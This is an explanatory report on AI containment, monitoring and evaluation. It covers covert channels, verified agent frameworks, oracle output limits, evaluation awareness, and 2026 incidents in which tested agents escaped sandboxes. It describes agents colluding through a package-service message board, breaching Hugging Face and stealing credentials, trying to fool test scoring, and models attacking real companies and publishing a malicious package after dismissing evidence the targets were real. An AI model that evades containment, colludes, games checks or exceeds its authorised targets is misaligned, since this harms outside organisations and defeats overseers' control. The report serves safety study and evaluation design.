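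Secrecy is the most important rule that a monitor can't enforce exactly. Suppose a program is given a secret bit and publishes a 0. This reveals nothing if the program would have published a 0 whatever the secret was, but it reveals the secret if the program would have published a 1 had the secret been 1. The monitor sees the same run in both cases. Whether information has leaked depends on what the program would have done in runs that never took place, so the rule fails the first condition.

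A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as a ban on publishing anything after reading the secret, though this also blocks some harmless programs. The most extreme such rule is to cut off the network altogether. Another approach is to alter the program, which Hamlen and colleagues illustrate with a file whose existence should stay secret. Nobody can decide in general whether a program's behaviour depends on the file, but an administrator can alter the program so that every directory listing leaves the file out. The program then behaves as it would if the file weren't there.

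The same idea applies to an AI sandbox. Removing an employee's name is a better way to keep an agent from using it than watching for misuse. This is hard to do thoroughly, as AISI found when its agent kept recovering the removed facts from other details.

### Lampson's problem of unintended channels

Schneider's result helps to explain why the confinement problem has been so hard to solve. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to keep confidential data from the owner of the program that processes it. The customer can tell from wrong answers that the program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

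Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels use files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program's owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service, in which the program could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can change the speed of the whole computer by varying its own workload, and another program can detect the change. The signal may be faint and noisy, but as long as the effect isn't zero, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, if slowly. Computer scientists now count covert channels among side channels.

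Total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson found it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. A supervisor program that the customer trusts could instead list the channels and block each one, but proving that every listed channel is blocked does not show that the list is complete. Lampson thought this approach possible in principle but doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

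Proving the supervisor correct does not guarantee containment either. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, when an operating system shares a processor fairly among programs, as it should, each program can detect the others' demand for processor time.

According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". To remove timing channels, the system would have to give each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity. Even that might not be enough, because the system's users can still sense time independently of it.

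Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much a covert channel can carry. Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the secret. A hypothetical channel that carries one bit per second could leak 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, in a two-hour test. At that rate, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25,000 years, but copying a 128-bit key would take just over two minutes. A limit on capacity can therefore be a strong guarantee against the theft of a model and almost none against the theft of a key. The limit also has to cover all the channels together, including any that nobody has found.

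### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats an AI agent's framework as the container. This framework is ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney prove that it never lets a forbidden event through, without trying to verify the model itself.

The proofs are written in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs about the code. The AI is represented as a procedure with no code inside it, so the proofs must cover every action it could return. They therefore hold however capable the AI is, and even if it is trying to escape. The interface is called "typed" because each action must belong to a fixed list of types, which is the only restriction on what the AI can return.

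The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state of the layer before a step, a is the action the AI chose, e is the event the layer emits, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the layer rejects an action, it emits an event with no effect. The proof has two parts. First, a simplified model of the layer must satisfy the policy at every step, whatever actions arrive. Second, every step of the detailed model must match a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding event, so that the detailed step obeys the policy whenever the simplified step does.

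The two models start in matching states, and if they match before a step, they match after it. By induction, they match for as long as the agent runs. Since every step of the simplified model is safe, every step of the detailed model is safe too. This argument holds however intelligent the AI is, because none of its premises concern intelligence.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface that allowed four kinds of action. The agent could read files only inside its workspace, call only the tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and the proofs, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The compiled program rejected every forbidden action in a series of tests.

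The experiments also showed that a correct proof can provide no protection. One of the two agents tested took actions that had no suitable entry in the standard policy template. When the language model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the corresponding list of actions empty. With no actions to check, the rule that every action on the list must be permitted was automatically satisfied. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three separate quality checks. Withholding the code at that stage avoided the empty list, but Moon and Varshney conclude that the method needs a further check.

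### How strong the guarantee is

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the range of hostile situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the situations someone has tested. A distributional guarantee covers a stated range of inputs with stated probabilities, and they think training a model to behave well could provide this level at most. A universal guarantee covers every action the interface allows. They put adversarial testing of models at the empirical level, along with ordinary sandboxes, whose builders check them in operation but don't prove them correct. They cite as an example a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and gave programs more privileges than they should have had.

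A guarantee called "universal" can cover fewer kinds of action than one called "empirical." The proof for PocketFlow covers every possible sequence of four kinds of action, while the sandbox underneath has to handle everything else the computer can do. A laboratory that replaced its sandbox with a verified framework would probably be worse off, and Moon and Varshney recommend using both.

Their guarantee depends on what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent has no way of affecting the world except through the verified interface. If the agent can reach the network by another path, the theorem still holds but has nothing to do with what happens next. Users must also trust the policy, Dafny itself, and the small piece of code that passes the model's choices to the verified layer. Several kinds of failure remain outside the proof:

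- Flaws in the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware are not part of the model, and neither are timing and other side channels.
- Misconfiguration can open a path that the model leaves out, as when staff wrongly believe they have cut the internet connection. It can also put the wrong tool on the approved list, in which case the layer will faithfully let the agent use it.
- Permitted actions can have harmful results. An agent might read a file it is allowed to read, find a password in it, and pass the password to a tool it is allowed to call.
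- People can act on what the agent tells them. The proof does not cover deception or manipulation, which depend on what a message means.

How much the interface lets the agent do matters most in high-risk experiments. If it allows only a few narrow actions, the proof gives a strong guarantee. If one of the actions is "run any command", the proof shows only that commands go through the approved route, and containment then depends on what those commands can do. Testing attack skill more or less requires that action. So the method suits an agent that reads documents or fills in forms much better than it suits the experiments in which a breach would be worst, though it could still protect the services around those experiments, such as the one that hands out software packages.

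*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) aims to prove that an add-on for an agent stays within its listed permissions. This project also depends on the layer beneath it. The software enforces the permissions before a request reaches the operating system, and the sandbox provides the next layer of defence.

### The case for a perfect sandbox

Some writers on boxed AI are far more optimistic and hold that developers could securely sandbox an AI of any capability with little or no loss of performance. They propose running it in a fully deterministic environment, with no clock, network or source of randomness, and choosing training data that reveals nothing about humans or the machine. The only unplanned information left would come from rare hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. They argue that even a superintelligence could learn nothing from these errors because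 they are random. To support this, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when all possible worlds are equally likely.

This argument is partly right. Removing the clock and the network closes real channels, and the proof about PocketFlow supports the claim that greater capability does not by itself defeat a guarantee. But the argument concerns what the AI can learn, and a container must also control what it can send. An outsider can still time the AI's answers, even if the AI has no clock. Determinism also does not remove flaws from the software that provides it. A flaw in the virtual machine will be there on every run, and OpenAI's attacking models found ways out of virtual machines that engineers had specially hardened.

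The claim about random errors is also slightly too strong. A single flipped bit that turns one number into another reveals something, though in practice very little, about how the machine stores numbers. Hardware errors also don't satisfy the theorem's condition that all worlds be equally likely.

The more serious problem is the claim that performance would not suffer. The computer might run just as fast, but the AI would be much less useful. To design a better processor, it would need to know how current factories work and what tools are available. A large language model has already learned a great deal about people from its training text, and a test of hacking ability has to include real software. Even abstract mathematics problems reveal something about the people who chose them. The proposal is most convincing for a system that receives only formal mathematics and returns only proofs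 that another program can check, but few of the experiments that laboratories most want to run are like that.

What remains is a set of narrower guarantees, each of which depends on assumptions that the proof itself doesn't establish.

| Guarantee | Assumptions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A particular program never takes a named action (proof before it runs) | The program doesn't change, and the specification describes the action correctly | Some safe programs have no proof; a modified program needs a new one |
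| A program takes no forbidden action within a time limit (run in a sandbox for the full time) | The sandbox holds, and the test reproduces every relevant input | Later actions; the cost of the full run |
| A named event never happens (monitor) | The monitor sees every way the event can occur, can stop the run first, and is safe from tampering | Secrecy; events that nobody named or that the monitor can only observe |
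| Covert channels carry no more than a set amount | The designers have found every channel and measured them together | Small secrets, such as passwords; unknown channels |
| The software around an AI never emits a forbidden event (containment verification) | Every effect passes through the typed interface, and the policy and proof tools are correct | Hardware and kernel flaws, side channels, misconfiguration, permitted actions with harmful results, people |
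| An AI learns only from the data people give it (deterministic sandbox) | The software has no flaws, there is no clock or network, and the data reveal nothing unintended | What the AI sends out; most useful tasks |

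## How much an isolated experiment can teach

Any useful container must let researchers see some output, such as an answer, a score or a log, and reading it can change what they believe and do. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, an essay from 2022, gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot. Lemoine came to believe that it was "a sweet kid", made confidential information about it public, invited a lawyer to represent it and lost his job. LaMDA probably didn't plan any of this, but a system that did have such a plan could use its output to get help from people outside.

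### Oracles and narrow answers

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle's answers can still have effects if someone acts on them.

The best-known evidence that an AI could escape a container through conversation alone is still the set of games in which Yudkowsky and Corwin tried to talk gatekeepers into releasing a pretend AI. Yudkowsky's five games are far too few to measure a success rate, because a player who won three of them could have a long-run rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. Neither player repeated the game with a narrower channel, so the games do not show how much it helps to restrict the AI's answers, which is what the designer of a container would most like to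 know.

The 2022 essay proposes a more systematic version. The player in the researcher's role gets a list of scientific questions and earns points for correct answers, but loses many points if the "AI", played by a team of persuasion experts, escapes. Average scores over many games would show which kinds of box best balance correct answers against the risk of escape. Because the persuaders are human, a good score would be weak evidence of how a box would perform with a more capable AI.

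How narrow can an answer be? Suppose an oracle answers ten questions, each by choosing one of four options. A choice among four carries 2 bits, so ten choices carry 20 bits, and the number of possible messages is

4^10 = 2^20 = 1,048,576,

or about a million. Twenty bits is two and a half bytes, less than three letters of ordinary stored text. The oracle couldn't use it to plead for release, and it certainly couldn't send out a copy of itself or a working attack program.

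The figure is correct only if the ten choices are the whole output. If the oracle may also decline to answer, it has five options per question and can send 5^10, or 9,765,625, different messages. If it has four options but staff can also tell a quick answer from a slow one, each answer carries 3 bits and the total rises to about a billion messages. The amount of information also grows with use. At 2 bits per answer, a hundred researchers who each ask ten questions receive 2,000 bits between them, enough for a couple of sentences.

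Narrowing the channel limits the length of a message, but acting on even a short message can do serious harm. For example, it takes only 2 bits to specify which of four drugs to give a patient, and the wrong drug can kill the patient.

The drawback is that researchers have to think of the possible answers beforehand, so they learn nothing about behaviour they didn't expect. Even a test of ability, which seems to need only a pass or a fail for each task, can mislead if researchers see nothing more. METR, which evaluates AI models, usually measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered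 neither figure reliable. Someone who had received only the passes and fails would have got the higher figure, with no sign of the cheating.

### When to open another channel

The essay's rule is to open a new channel only if its expected scientific value exceeds the expected cost of the added risk. In symbols, the condition is

*B > Δp × L*,

where *B* is the expected benefit, *Δp* is the increase in the probability of escape, and *L* is the loss an escape would cause. If an escape would be 10,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, the channel is worth opening only if it raises the probability of escape by less than one in 10,000.

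The added risk increases with the AI's abilities and decreases with the strength of the box. Researchers should therefore start with the tests that teach them the most per bit of output, such as an automated test that returns a single percentage. If the AI passes, they can go on to experiments with more output, then to coarse tools for examining its internal workings, and only then to finer ones. After any failure, they retrain the AI or shelve it. The essay draws the unusual conclusion that a laboratory with a sufficiently capable AI should often take away an interpretability tool or an alignment researcher, because each is another way for the AI to influence people.

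This seems a sensible order in which to run tests, but treating it as a calculation requires numbers that nobody has. The essay acknowledges that an experiment's benefit and the danger from an AI of unknown ability are both very hard to predict, and that a given number of bits is less risky when people have time to examine them.

The rule also needs adjusting for present-day agents, because more output can make escape less likely by giving monitors more to check. OpenAI's monitors check the complete record of what its most capable models do, including their chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. Removing that output would protect staff from persuasion, which is the smaller problem at present, but it would make it harder to notice an agent attacking the sandbox. It is better to have programs check nearly everything and people read much less, although the programs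 can miss things or be fooled.

### From the container to the world

Even if the container holds and the AI behaves well, researchers have to ask two questions before drawing conclusions about its behaviour in use. Anthropic, for its own audits, asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and whether the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere.

An agent without a network connection cannot attack other people's systems, whatever it would do with one, so testers plant opportunities for misuse inside the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, describes one such test. Staff took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second flag in the software surrounding the test, which the model had no permission to attack. With safeguards off and at the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial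 attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

AISI gave Astra a different test, a difficult simulated hacking challenge in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated all the replies, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Someone who had seen only the earlier test might have concluded that Astra leaves forbidden targets alone. OpenAI itself cautions that its planted targets provide limited evidence about other tasks.

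The system that people eventually use may also differ from the one tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. The instructions a developer adds can also change a model's behaviour considerably. In simulated office work, Sol caused unintended harm, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8 per cent of runs on its own and in 8.0 per cent when it had a policy on when to ask the user for approval. Testing Sol without the policy would therefore have overstated the risk of using it with the policy.

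Changes after release can increase the risk. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month it had to add an appendix on "dots", always-on agents it had built on the same model. An agent that runs continuously for one person can get into situations that never come up in a test lasting a few hours.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a test with the right opportunities and the right version of the model can mislead if the model recognises it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test. Apollo looks for signs of it in the chain of thought and reported these rates in its assessments of Sol and Astra:

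| Assessment | Model | Samples in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | An earlier version of GPT-5.5 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |

The awareness rates for Sol (16 per cent) and Astra (41.1 per cent) aren't comparable, because they come from separate assessments and GPT-5.5 has a different rate in each. Apollo also had no access to Sol's reasoning when it assessed Astra. Comparisons within each assessment are sounder. Sol mentioned tests less often than GPT-5.5, and Astra mentioned them more often.

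In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless judged that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

Experiments provide evidence that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of an older model, o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed its thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such thoughts. Tests of o3 would therefore have understated its misbehaviour.

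Conversely, a model that thinks nothing around it is real may be careless. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulated internet was real, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only what it correctly took to be fake, the result would be much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they went beyond the limits set for them.

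Measuring awareness is difficult because asking the model whether this looks like a test suggests that it is one, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. Reading the chain of thought avoids that problem but misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview as well as its text, and found unwritten awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, against 0.8 per cent in which the text mentioned it. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access, and argues that until then they should assume awareness affects every result.

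This also makes Sol's lower rate hard to interpret. Sol might have recognised fewer tests, or it might have recognised them without writing that it had. In its report on Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought that no ordinary test before release could settle the matter. But some of this worry depends on how well a model understands its tests. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. A model that misunderstands a test that often can't reliably give the testers the result they hope for.

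One remedy is to build tests from real work. To predict how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 of its staff's past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judging model then tried to tell the original from the imitation. It picked the imitation as real 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test.

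Astra still showed signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of these runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original work, which had come from a mixture of models. Even so, these simulations are some of the best evidence that contained behaviour can carry over to real use. The same kind of simulation had indicated that Sol would overstep serious limits more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored Sol in use by its staff. The method works because people will keep setting similar tasks. It can't include tasks that nobody has thought of yet, which are the main concern with a model that has new abilities.

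### Raising AI in simulated worlds

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, an essay on AI alignment, proposes a more radical solution to evaluation awareness. Developers would raise AI agents from the start in "simboxes", simulated worlds that the agents couldn't recognise as artificial. The agents would learn, cooperate and compete without ever encountering the idea of a simulation. Information would flow only outwards, so human judges could read the agents' thoughts and score how much they cared about others, but the agents would never learn their scores and couldn't adjust to them.

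In the final test, one agent wins decisive power over its world, where magic stands in for advanced technology. It can sacrifice its life to bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Developers would keep the designs whose agents choose well. The essay compares this with how engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation because real tests are dangerous or expensive.

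The main objection is that good behaviour in a simbox need not carry over to the real world. Developers would take a learning program out of the simbox, and the same program could produce a kind agent in one world and a dangerous one in another. A simulated world without humans also leaves the agents' treatment of humans untested, but real participants would bring in knowledge of the outside world and become targets for persuasion.

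Supporters reply that the aim is to teach something more general than kindness to humans. Agents that learn to serve the values of many kinds of creature, in many different worlds, should be able to serve ours too. They add that altruism depends much less on physical detail than a nuclear explosion does, so the simulation can be crude. This is a reasonable hope, but it assumes that "serving others' values" is a single thing that an agent can learn in full. An agent might instead learn to help whatever looks alive to it in the simulation, and make odd mistakes about what is alive in the real world.

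The proposal also fits poorly with the systems that laboratories now build. Language models are trained on text about simulations, AI tests and probably the simbox idea itself. Developers could train an agent without this knowledge, but the agent they eventually want to sell will need it, so the test would have covered a different agent. Simboxes are most useful for comparing training methods early on, while the agents are still too weak to do much harm if they turn out badly.

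### The dispute over live internet access

In August 2026, after models had broken into real organisations during tests, security specialists began to debate whether test sandboxes should deliberately have internet access. For a generation, companies had isolated sandboxes so that dangerous software couldn't harm anyone outside. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing firm Irregular, and others think that evaluators may have to let some models onto realistic networks, perhaps even the live internet, under controlled conditions. Lahav argued that evaluators are obliged to find out what the models can do, which means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

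AISI's experience gives this argument some support. In one of its simulated company networks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts. According to OpenAI, AISI says this shows the model can attack small, weakly defended networks, and that its test networks are much simpler and smaller than those of real companies. Nobody can infer from such a score how the model would do against a large company with an alert security team. In an evaluation that started in July 2026, AISI turned on live internet access. OpenAI later explained that this was meant to let agents download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Some models went beyond the targets AISI had set.

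Others think that giving models internet access during tests is too risky. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing models from reaching the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". A model that escapes such a test also lacks its usual safeguards. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne said that there may be victims nobody knows about, which makes it hard to claim that the risk of a live connection is small. Irregular, whose misconfigured tests had let models onto the internet, cut off access entirely. According to Semafor's source, it won't restore access until it has a new process for keeping models contained.

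Lahav is right that evaluators underestimate or misjudge some abilities when they test in a bare sandbox, but the remedy doesn't have to be the live internet. A laboratory could build larger practice networks with active defenders and stock them with copies of real websites and software. This would cost more than an ordinary connection, and the copies would go out of date. A live connection wouldn't remove evaluation awareness either, since AISI's instructions described the task as a capture-the-flag exercise. Unlike a good copy, the internet offers real companies and real people, who would be harmed if the controls failed.

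## How containers failed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither company had meant the agents to have internet access. OpenAI's agents got out by attacking a service inside the container, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Both cases cast doubt on the first premise of the argument for the safe container, which is that the boundary holds or its failures are small.

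### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The trouble began in training on 8 May, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service, the internal server from which agents install software. It failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note in the package service asking for a copy. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

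By 26 May, agents had found a way through the package service to the internet. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service itself. Staff saw parts of this but let the tests continue until the agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. Staff then rebuilt it, withdrew the password that the agents had shared, and blocked the flaws they knew about. The attack tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again, using a flaw that nobody had known about.

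The agents also set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online and posted them for the others. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's own systems, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to help. About 700 eventually joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack started, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

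In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of the company's computers. They copied four private code repositories, took passwords and keys, and read some private data. They also used accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

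Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the intruder had touched its data. OpenAI discovered its own part only because agents also attacked its systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service. The secure reset that Babcock and colleagues called for is meant to prevent agents from using what earlier agents leave behind. While following up the alert on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

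### Why the agents did it

No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those are probably impossible, because not every flaw in a program can be exploited. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more time were more likely to join the board. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

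In its first statement, OpenAI said that the models had been after the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. They didn't expect this to be enough, because the published benchmark has a second AI system check how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI had left that check out of its version, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. This account seems more convincing than OpenAI's, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no proper solution to steal.

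OpenAI's first statement also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. That describes the group better than the individual agents, some of which ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks because the results would help the others. Agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it to help their peers. An agent working alone would have had little reason to sacrifice its own task, since it would have had nobody to pass the results to.

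### The protections that were off

To measure the models' full attack skill, OpenAI ran the tests without its products' classifiers and with models less inclined to refuse. But the agents also lacked two protections that have less to do with refusing: the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI gives its public coding agent, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect.

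In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI restored the instructions and the product's surrounding software, and attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell to less than one per cent of their earlier rate. The reviewing model, run on records of the incident, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results suggest that OpenAI switched off more than it needed to. A model that attacks only its assigned target still shows how well it can attack. OpenAI would have to check that the extra instructions don't lower scores on legitimate attacks, and it doesn't report doing so.

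Some of the technical layers worked. On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet directly. The network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. That service was the shared weakness because it had a route to the outside that the sandboxes lacked, every agent could reach it, and it stored what one agent left for the next.

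Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories "can no longer guarantee" that agents will stay inside their test environments. Strictly speaking, laboratories could never guarantee this. One OpenAI design limited agents to installing packages, but it assumed that complicated third-party software had no serious flaws, which nobody had proved.

### Anthropic's three incidents

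OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents across six runs. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, which evaluates models for Anthropic.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional company as its target. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The connection was in fact live, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The models entered real systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and didn't need to break out of anything to do so. They ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products,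 though they kept their safety training.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, made no headway against its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. In four runs it broke into that company's systems, where it obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, and carried on.
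- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
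- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and stopped the attack.

Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. The warning was justified, because Anthropic later judged the conduct of Mythos 5, a newer model than Opus 4.7, to be the most worrying of the three.

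In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it reached an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

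| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff assumed | Agents could install packages but could not reach the internet or each other | The test environments had no internet connection |
| What was false | The package service had unknown flaws, and agents could leave messages in it | A misconfiguration had left the connection open |
| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Anthropic found three incidents in late July, the earliest from April, and the January incident in August |
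| Harm to outsiders | Administrator-level access at Hugging Face; stolen credentials, code and data; misuse of accounts on four other services | Break-ins at several organisations; stolen credentials and data; a deleted user account; a malicious package that ran on 15 systems |
| Main changes | Stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network control, removal of the package service, wider monitoring | Real-time blocking of escape attempts, stronger sandboxes, new rules for outside testers |

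The affected organisations were in a position to notice the harm before staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, but only Hugging Face did. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had seen nothing unusual. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that the company's own systems might never have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

### Operational failure or failure of alignment?

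In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. An operational failure is a human or equipment error, such as a wrong network setting. In an alignment failure, the model acts in ways its developers would not want, even though it has the information to do better. Anthropic argued that its models had reason to think the real systems they encountered were part of the exercise, because their instructions said there was no internet. OpenAI's agents had no similar reason to think real systems were part of an exercise.

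If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. One restart point for Mythos 5 was just before it committed to publishing its package. Evidence that the network was real raised the share of restarts in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. However, the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without this evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 per cent of restarts.

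Mythos 5 was also able to read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model followed about 1 per cent of its actions with a clear statement that the systems were real. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the systems were real, while the original model was busy with its task. But a gap that large is hard to explain by inattention alone, especially as the model had raised the question itself and then dismissed it.

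The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after the same treatment. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it had recognised a real company, letting it take up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might still have stopped eventually. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be

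1 − (1 − 0.055)^20 ≈ 0.68,

or about two in three. If a model that has talked itself into continuing once tends to do so again, the chance could be far lower. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and in both cases the model could do a good deal of damage first.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to fitting the original explanation, but its mistake was about permission. It knew the company was real but assumed it had agreed to take part. When Anthropic added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, the share of restarts in which the model touched the system fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. Still, the model almost never checked whether the company had agreed. Whenever Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded that nobody had.

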